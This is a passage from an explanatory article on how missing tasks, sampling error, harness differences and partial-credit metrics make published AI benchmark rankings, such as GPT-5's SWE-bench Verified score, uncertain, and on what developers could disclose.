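The comparison with Claude Opus 4.1 would need far more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true difference of one point 80% of the time takes 36 runs per model at the median run-to-run variation. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a difference of 0.4 points would take about 220 runs per model. Even those runs would not show which model scores higher on the full benchmark, because they would not include the 23 excluded tasks.

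### Comparing two models on a sample of tasks

If the claim is about coding ability, the simplest test of a lead treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²), which is 2.9 points for GPT-5 and o3. Scaling this to the full benchmark and applying the method above turns the lead of 0.9 to 10.1 points into a range of −3.6 to 14.7 points, which includes zero, so either model could be ahead.

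In the previous section, the bounds settled which model scores higher in 22 pairs among the eight models. When each comparison allows for sampling error in this way, 18 of those pairs are still settled. GPT-5's lead over o4-mini is also no longer certain, and neither are Claude Opus 4.1's leads over GPT-5 mini and o3.

This unpaired test ignores useful information, because OpenAI gave GPT-5 and o3 the same 477 tasks. If both models find the same tasks hard, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and affects their difference much less. Miller therefore recommends comparing models task by task. The standard error of the paired difference is

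√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub> × correlation)

where the correlation shows how closely the two models' results match across tasks. OpenAI did not publish results for each task, so outsiders can't calculate it. Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified and other tests: the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's own score. For GPT-5 and o3, that is 2.0 points, down from 2.9.

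| Method | GPT-5's lead over o3, worst case for the excluded tasks | The same, if both pass equal shares of the excluded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks, scores taken as exact | 0.9 to 10.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Sampled tasks, unpaired | −3.6 to 14.7 | 0.1 to 11.0 |
| Sampled tasks, paired (Wang's rule) | −2.2 to 13.2 | 1.8 to 9.2 |
| Sampled tasks, paired, o3 passes nothing that GPT-5 fails | −0.7 to 11.8 | 3.5 to 7.5 |

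The last row shows the most favourable result that pairing could give in a single run, and the worst-case range still includes zero. Results for each reported task would therefore not prove that GPT-5 is the better coder. If we also assume that the excluded tasks are equally hard for both models, the lead is clear, and pairing moves it well away from zero.

Counting tasks shows why. A paired test uses only the tasks on which the models disagree, meaning that exactly one of them passes. Liu and colleagues give the condition for a significant difference when no results are missing, which is that the lead must exceed roughly 1.96 times the square root of the number of disagreements. Combining this with the worst-case rule, and using 1.645 for the reason given earlier, A outranks B if

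*P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub> > 1.645 × √(number of disagreements)

GPT-5 leads o3 by 27.7 tasks, and 23 are missing, which leaves 4.7 on the left-hand side. The inequality then holds only if the two models disagree on no more than eight tasks, but a lead of 27.7 tasks requires at least that many disagreements. Wang's rule implies about 90 disagreements, in which case GPT-5 would need a lead of 39 tasks, or about 8 points, to be certain of ranking higher.

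Small leads often fail this kind of test even when every task has a result. Liu and colleagues applied a paired test to the top thirty systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs of neighbours. The median gap between neighbours was one task, while the median number of tasks that only one of the two systems solved was 61. With that many disagreements, a gap must be about 15 tasks to be significant. On the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and 24 systems of very different strength, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Each system was run only once, so the tests can't distinguish real differences between systems from run-to-run variation.

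Averaging several runs makes paired tests more powerful. Wang found that when two models are compared question by question, most of the remaining variation in their score difference usually comes from randomness in their answers, which averaging reduces. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest significant difference falls from about 11 points without pairing to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with averaging over many runs as well.

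Neuhof and Benjamini also use paired tests to build intervals for each model's rank. A popular alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing results and ranks the models each time. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the bootstrap worked well when the models truly differed. When some were tied, its intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from paired tests. The choice of method therefore matters at the top of a leaderboard, where many models are nearly tied.

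An analyst can account for missing tasks in a rank interval by testing each pair of models under the worst case for the leader and counting only the differences that remain significant.

### Missing answers and sampling error in a survey benchmark

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applies bounds and sampling error to the same comparisons, so it shows how much each contributes. The researchers tested whether language models can predict how real people answer surveys. For 430 people, they gave nine models six kinds of profile, such as demographic details alone or with the person's earlier answers. They then compared the prediction errors for every pair of profile types, which made 270 comparisons across 15 pairs, nine models and two repetitions.

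The models did not always give a valid answer. Chidichimo and colleagues allowed each missing answer to have any error from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (as wrong as possible) and calculated the lowest and highest possible difference between the two profile types. To account for sampling error, they used a bootstrap, drawing 430 people with replacement 500 times and recalculating both bounds each time. The final range ran from the 2.5th percentile of the lower bound to the 97.5th percentile of the upper bound.

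| Uncertainty included | Comparisons out of 270 in which the range excludes zero |
|---|---|
| Missing answers only | 256 |
| Sampling error only (questions with two valid answers) | 117 |
| Both | 102 |

Sampling error left the direction unclear in more comparisons than missing answers did. Missing answers alone left it unclear in 14. Of the 117 comparisons that were clear after accounting for sampling error alone, 15 became unclear when missing answers were included too. One of these involved the model Mistral Small. Adding earlier answers and a summary of the person's self-description seemed to make its predictions worse, by 0.015 on the error scale. With missing answers alone, the increase could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.019, but with sampling error included, the range was −0.005 to 0.032.

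The 270 comparisons overlap, since they reuse the same people and each kind of profile appears in five pairs, so 102 out of 270 is not a success rate for independent tests. The bootstrap drew new samples of people but kept the same questions, so the ranges apply to other people answering this survey, not to other surveys. Chidichimo and colleagues left 2.5% at each end, which is slightly more cautious than Imbens and Manski would require. Narrower ranges might have excluded zero in a few more cases.

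Missing answers mattered little here because there were few. Even in the comparison with the most gaps, both profiles had valid answers to 187 of 216 questions. For GPT-5 and o3, the missing tasks account for 9.2 points of the unpaired range and sampling error for 9.1.

### Which uncertainty dominates

The next table shows how the balance changes for a hypothetical model that passes 75% of the reported tasks and has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks. The standard deviation is proportionally higher for smaller benchmarks and lower for larger ones. The last two columns give the extra width of the 95% range, in points, for the two kinds of claim.

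| Tasks in the benchmark (*N*) | Missing (*m*) | Runs | Width from missing tasks | Added for a claim about these tasks | Added for a claim about ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 23 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 23 | No limit | 4.6 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 100 | 1 | 20.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 16.9 | 22.0 |
| 50,000 | 2,300 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

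Chance usually adds more uncertainty than a few missing tasks on small benchmarks, but on large ones even a small percentage of missing tasks can outweigh it. For a claim about ability based on a single run, the two add equal uncertainty when *m* is about 3.3 × √[*ns*(1 − *s*)]. At a pass rate of 75%, that is 31 missing tasks out of 500 (6%), but only about 320 out of 50,000 (0.6%).

Extra runs reduce only the run-to-run variance, which Miller's formula divides by the number of runs per task. In one of his examples, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, using two runs instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and using four reduces it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding tasks can reduce it.

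The width from missing tasks, *m*/*N*, does not depend on the number of runs, because each new run covers the same 477 tasks and gives no information about the other 23. If OpenAI averaged two runs, the range for GPT-5's score on the 500 tasks is 8.0 points wide. A hundred more runs on the same 477 tasks would reduce that to 5.1 points, while a single run on the 23 missing tasks would reduce it to about 4.3.

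## Checking what the interval leaves out and reporting the result

The identification interval bounds the score the model would have received on the full benchmark if the developer had run the excluded tasks in the same set-up. It does not predict the score another tester would get. For example, GPT-5 scored 69.0% in Vals AI's tests, which is below the worst-case lower bound of 71.5%. The 23 missing tasks can't explain this gap, so it must come from the set-up, chance, or both.

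### Differences the interval does not correct

Two scores that both cover every task can still differ because of the scaffold, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the grading, the benchmark version, or training on the answers.

Grading matters most when people or AI models judge the work. Snorkel AI (2026) replaced the single AI judge on its coding benchmark with a panel of two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and averaged their scores. This lowered scores by around 4% on average, even though no tasks were missing. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests, which give steadier results but don't check everything a project's maintainers care about. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed code changes written by five models, including GPT-5, and would have rejected many that passed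 the tests.

A model trained on a coding benchmark's answers can pass a task by remembering the fix. The pass still counts, so the bounds on the model's full-benchmark score are still correct, but the score is weaker evidence of how the model would do on new code. The pass rate alone doesn't show how many passes came from memory. OpenAI called SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" in this way when it stopped reporting the benchmark.

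### How large the set-up differences are

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores and warned that many come from different set-ups. They write that rerunning the same prompts can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and changing the harness (the software that runs and grades the test) can change it by more than 5. GPT-5's interval is 4.6 points wide, so changing the harness could change its score more than the 23 missing tasks could.

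Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute both figures to Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, but the main text of that paper contains neither. The paper's measurements suggest that 5 points is a low estimate for older models. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, switching between two common prompt styles raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. Mistral-7B's lead grew from about 10 points to more than 46. Using the same set-up for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may suit one better.

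Biderman and colleagues rely on an earlier Hugging Face post, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, for evidence of differences between harnesses. Hugging Face ran three implementations of the knowledge test MMLU, which gave different scores and ranked the models differently. In one example from that work, reported by Analytics India Magazine, LLaMA 65B had a published score of 63.7% with the original code but scored 48.8% with another harness.

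The figure of 1 to 3 points for the typical difference between two runs is easier to support. Biderman and colleagues reproduce a chart in which one run and ten runs of a science test lead to very different conclusions about which models are better, though they don't give the variation in points. Bjarnason and colleagues provide direct evidence. They report standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which are consistent with the figure.

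Evidence on harnesses for coding agents is less precise. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and reran key models. It reports that performance improved "significantly", but gives no figure. Even a figure wouldn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because all three changed at once. Before the upgrade, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 63% in Epoch AI's tests, 11.5 points below Anthropic's own result. If Epoch AI was already leaving out the 16 tasks it omits, they could account for at most 1.2 of those points.

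*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research organisation Center for AI Safety (CAIS), found a similar effect on this harder benchmark. GPT-5.4 models scored higher with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with one that offered only a command line.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and reports the largest shifts. One benchmark, SecEval, limited answers to five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The grader found a few correct answer letters in the error messages and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Because the original score counted every question, its identification interval had zero width even though the score was wrong by 81 points.

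Berriche and colleagues also describe a missing-data problem. On one task of the benchmark CTI-Bench, the grading program could read only two of the model Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark's scoring excluded unreadable answers, so the reported score was 100.0%. Counting them as failures gives 0.2%, and the worst-case interval runs from 0.2% to 100%. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the prompt and grading, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

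Such cases are extreme. Changing the program that extracts answers moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3 points. A developer would also notice if its best model scored 0.3%, though it might check a rival's low score less carefully. It is more worrying that nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark after standardization. The audit covers only cybersecurity, and its standard set-up is not presented as the correct one.

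| What changed | Example | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Results on the excluded tasks | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, all failed or all passed | 4.6 |
| Repeated runs | SWE-bench Verified, best and worst of ten runs | 2.2 to 6.0 |
| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 Cybench challenges, 1 or 30 | 7 |
| Benchmark version | Terminal-Bench 2.0 or 2.1 | up to 12 |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5 on 300 CyberGym tasks, minimal or high | 14.3 |
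| Harness | LLaMA 65B on MMLU | 14.9 |
| Prompt style | Mistral-7B on ARC | 22.3 |
| Output limit | GPT-5.4 on SecEval | 81.1 |

These differences come from different models and benchmarks, so adding them to GPT-5's interval would make no sense. They are more useful for judging how robust a settled ranking is. The gap between the leader's lowest possible score and the trailing model's highest can be compared with a plausible set-up effect. Claude Opus 4.1 leads o3 on SWE-bench Verified by at least 4.0 points, less than the 5 points that a change of harness can easily produce. The ranking is settled for the set-ups that Anthropic and OpenAI used, but a common scaffold might reverse it. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.6's lowest possible score is 33 points above Grok 4.20's reported score, and few of the differences in the table are that large.

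### Ranking models or ranking systems

Whether set-up differences count as errors depends on the claim. A customer who will use a model with its developer's scaffold wants to compare complete systems, but someone who asks which model is better wants a ranking that would stay the same if the scaffold changed.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well nine agent benchmarks support claims about complete systems and about the underlying models. Their reliability score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems and, depending on the benchmark, between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models.

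Running more tasks would do little to make model rankings more reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, because extra tasks don't show how a model performs with other scaffolds. Only two of the nine benchmarks could exceed 0.75 this way, and a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified was not one of them. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is weak, since only two of its 24 models ran with both available scaffolds. But it suggests that running the 23 missing tasks would help more in determining which developer's system scores higher than in determining which model is better.

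They also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. This makes it harder to predict GPT-5's results on the excluded tasks from other systems' results, unless the systems use similar scaffolds.

### A partial-credit score and a full-completion score

Worst-case bounds also can't correct for a difference in metric. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a computer. The score covers the benchmark's offline set and gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. If a score of 20.6% on the same benchmark counts only tasks completed in full, the two scores can't be ranked, despite the large gap between them.

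Suppose each task earns between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the average with partial credit, *f* the share of tasks completed in full, and *c* the most credit that an unfinished task can earn. A completed task adds 1 to the total and an unfinished one adds between 0 and *c*, so

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) ≤ *f* ≤ *p*

If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. GPT-6 Astra therefore completed at most 72.6% of the offline tasks, and it reached that maximum only if every unfinished task earned nothing. It might have completed none, for example if it earned 72.6% of the credit on every task. If unfinished tasks could earn no more than half credit, it must have completed at least 45.2%. If they could earn up to 90%, the lower limit is zero.

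GPT-6 Astra's full-completion score would be exactly 20.6% if it averaged 65.5% credit on unfinished tasks, which is high but possible. On the InfraBench repair jobs discussed earlier, Fable 5 averaged 89.2% with partial credit and made a perfect repair in 77.8% of attempts, so it averaged about 51% on its imperfect attempts. If GPT-6 Astra also averaged 51% on unfinished tasks, it would have completed about 44% of the tasks. InfraBench is a different benchmark and Fable 5 is a different model, so this only illustrates how much the full-completion score depends on partial credit.

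The other system's partial-credit score is just as uncertain. An agent that completes 20.6% of tasks has an average of at least 20.6%, but its average could exceed GPT-6 Astra's if it nearly finishes the rest. The two published numbers therefore don't show which system leads on either metric.

If the other score covers the whole benchmark, the two scores also cover different sets of tasks, because GPT-6 Astra's covers only the offline set. If the offline set made up 90% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's highest possible full-completion score on the whole benchmark would be 75.3% (0.9 × 72.6% + 10%). OpenAI could resolve the metric mismatch by publishing the number of tasks completed in full.

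### What an analyst should report

Anyone who checks a published ranking should give readers enough information to redo the calculation and to replace any assumption they reject. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, a complete report fits in a short table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-5 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified |
| Target | Pass rate on all 500 tasks, with each developer's own set-up |
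| *N* and *n* | GPT-5: 500 and 477. Claude Opus 4.1: 500 and 500 |
| Reason for exclusion | According to OpenAI, the tasks didn't run or pass reliably on its infrastructure. It used the same list in April 2025 |
| Worst-case bounds | GPT-5: 71.5% to 76.1%. Claude Opus 4.1: 74.5% |
| Preferred assumption | GPT-5's pass rate on the excluded tasks is within 20 points of its reported score, which gives 74.0% to 75.8% |
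| Break-even rate | 66%, or 16 of the 23 tasks in a single run |
| Verdict | Not settled, with or without the assumption |
| Not covered | Different scaffolds, an unknown number of runs, possible training on the answers |

The target comes first because everything below depends on it. The analyst should give a reason for the preferred assumption, as was done earlier for the limit of 20 points. If the analyst changes the assumption after seeing the verdict, they should report both versions.

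The verdict should say whether the ranking is settled without assumptions, settled only under the stated assumption, or not settled. "GPT-5 is probably ahead" doesn't tell readers which of these applies. Someone with room for only a few sentences could write:

> GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of the 500 tasks, so its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on all 500. GPT-5 would lead only if it passed at least about two-thirds of the 23 missing tasks.

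### What developers should publish

Most of this work would be easier if developers published the names of the excluded tasks, a result for each task, and a second score that counts the exclusions as failures. Each would remove a different part of the uncertainty. OpenAI has named the excluded tasks for GPT-5 and published a score that counts them as failures for GPT-4.1.

| Disclosure | What readers learn | What stays uncertain |
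|---|---|---|
| Score with exclusions counted as failures | The lowest possible full-benchmark score | How far the true score is above it |
| Names of the excluded tasks | Whether two scores omit the same tasks, and how other systems did on them | The model's own results on them |
| A result for each reported task | Which model did better on the shared tasks, if the rival also publishes its results | The excluded tasks |
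| Results on the excluded tasks from working machines | The full-benchmark score | Chance and set-up differences |
| Results from every run | The run-to-run variation | Whether other tasks would give the same order |
| Prompts, scaffold, settings and raw outputs | How to rerun or regrade the test | Whether the model trained on the answers |

For a simple pass rate, anyone who knows *N*, *n* and *s* can calculate the score with exclusions counted as failures, so publishing it adds no new information. Putting it beside the headline score still helps, because people who copy the headline number will see it. For a benchmark that averages over categories or uses an unusual scoring rule, outsiders often can't calculate this score, so publishing it also narrows the range they can establish for the full-benchmark score.

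Raw outputs let other people correct some mistakes without paying to run the model again. Berriche and colleagues used stored outputs to test different grading rules and denominators, but they had to generate new answers when they changed a prompt or a token limit. Written documentation is often not enough to repeat a test. In their audit, it was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings (nine per benchmark).

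Some evaluators already publish much of this. Epoch AI gives its number of exclusions, the usual reasons for them, its token limits and a dated list of changes, and lets readers browse its logs. METR was able to ask maintainers to review GPT-5's code because Epoch AI had made its runs available. Earlier, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM published every prompt and prediction for the major models it tested and compared its scores with the developers' own.

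### What Evaluation Cards already record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for such information and a public tool that applies it to about 102,000 results. Each card combines details of the benchmark, the model and the test run. It shows whether the developer or a third party ran the test, and which settings are missing, such as the temperature, prompt template or token limit. It also warns readers when set-ups differ or when organisations report noticeably different scores.

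Every score on a card has a path that ends with the part of the benchmark covered and the metric used. This would distinguish GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit score on the offline set of OSWorld 2.0 from a full-completion score on all tasks. OpenAI's 23 exclusions are harder to represent this way, because they belong to one developer's test runs and aren't an official part of the benchmark. But the database that supplies the cards' test results can also store a result for each task, and a developer that used this option would show exactly which tasks were missing.

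The difficulty is getting developers to supply the data. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. They also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so readers usually have no second score to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Few metrics had been reported by several organisations, and these may be unusual, since people may be more likely to retest results they doubt.

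### Reasons for withholding results

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. Full outputs can reveal the answers to a private test, which future models might then learn in training. In cybersecurity, outputs can also contain working attacks. Berriche and colleagues criticize poor documentation, but they withhold question-level content from a public database on ethical grounds and release total scores and settings instead.

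Developers also have practical and commercial reasons not to release this information. Biderman and colleagues accept that releasing evaluation code is difficult when it depends on a company's internal software. Competitors could also learn from transcripts how a developer's scaffold works. Preparing the information takes time too, which is one reason Reuel and colleagues collect it from existing sources where possible instead of asking developers to fill in another form.

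These reasons apply much more to transcripts and code than to a list of passes and failures. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their human fixes are public, so a list of 477 results would reveal no answers, and it would reveal no details of OpenAI's scaffold. It would show rivals which tasks GPT-5 failed, but they could find that out by running the model.

For a private benchmark, even the task names may reveal too much. A developer could replace them with code numbers that stay the same for every model, so that readers could still match results. If that also reveals too much, the developer could publish the number of exclusions, the reason for each and the pass rate at each level of difficulty. An outside evaluator with access to the tasks could then confirm the figures and run the excluded tasks on its own machines.
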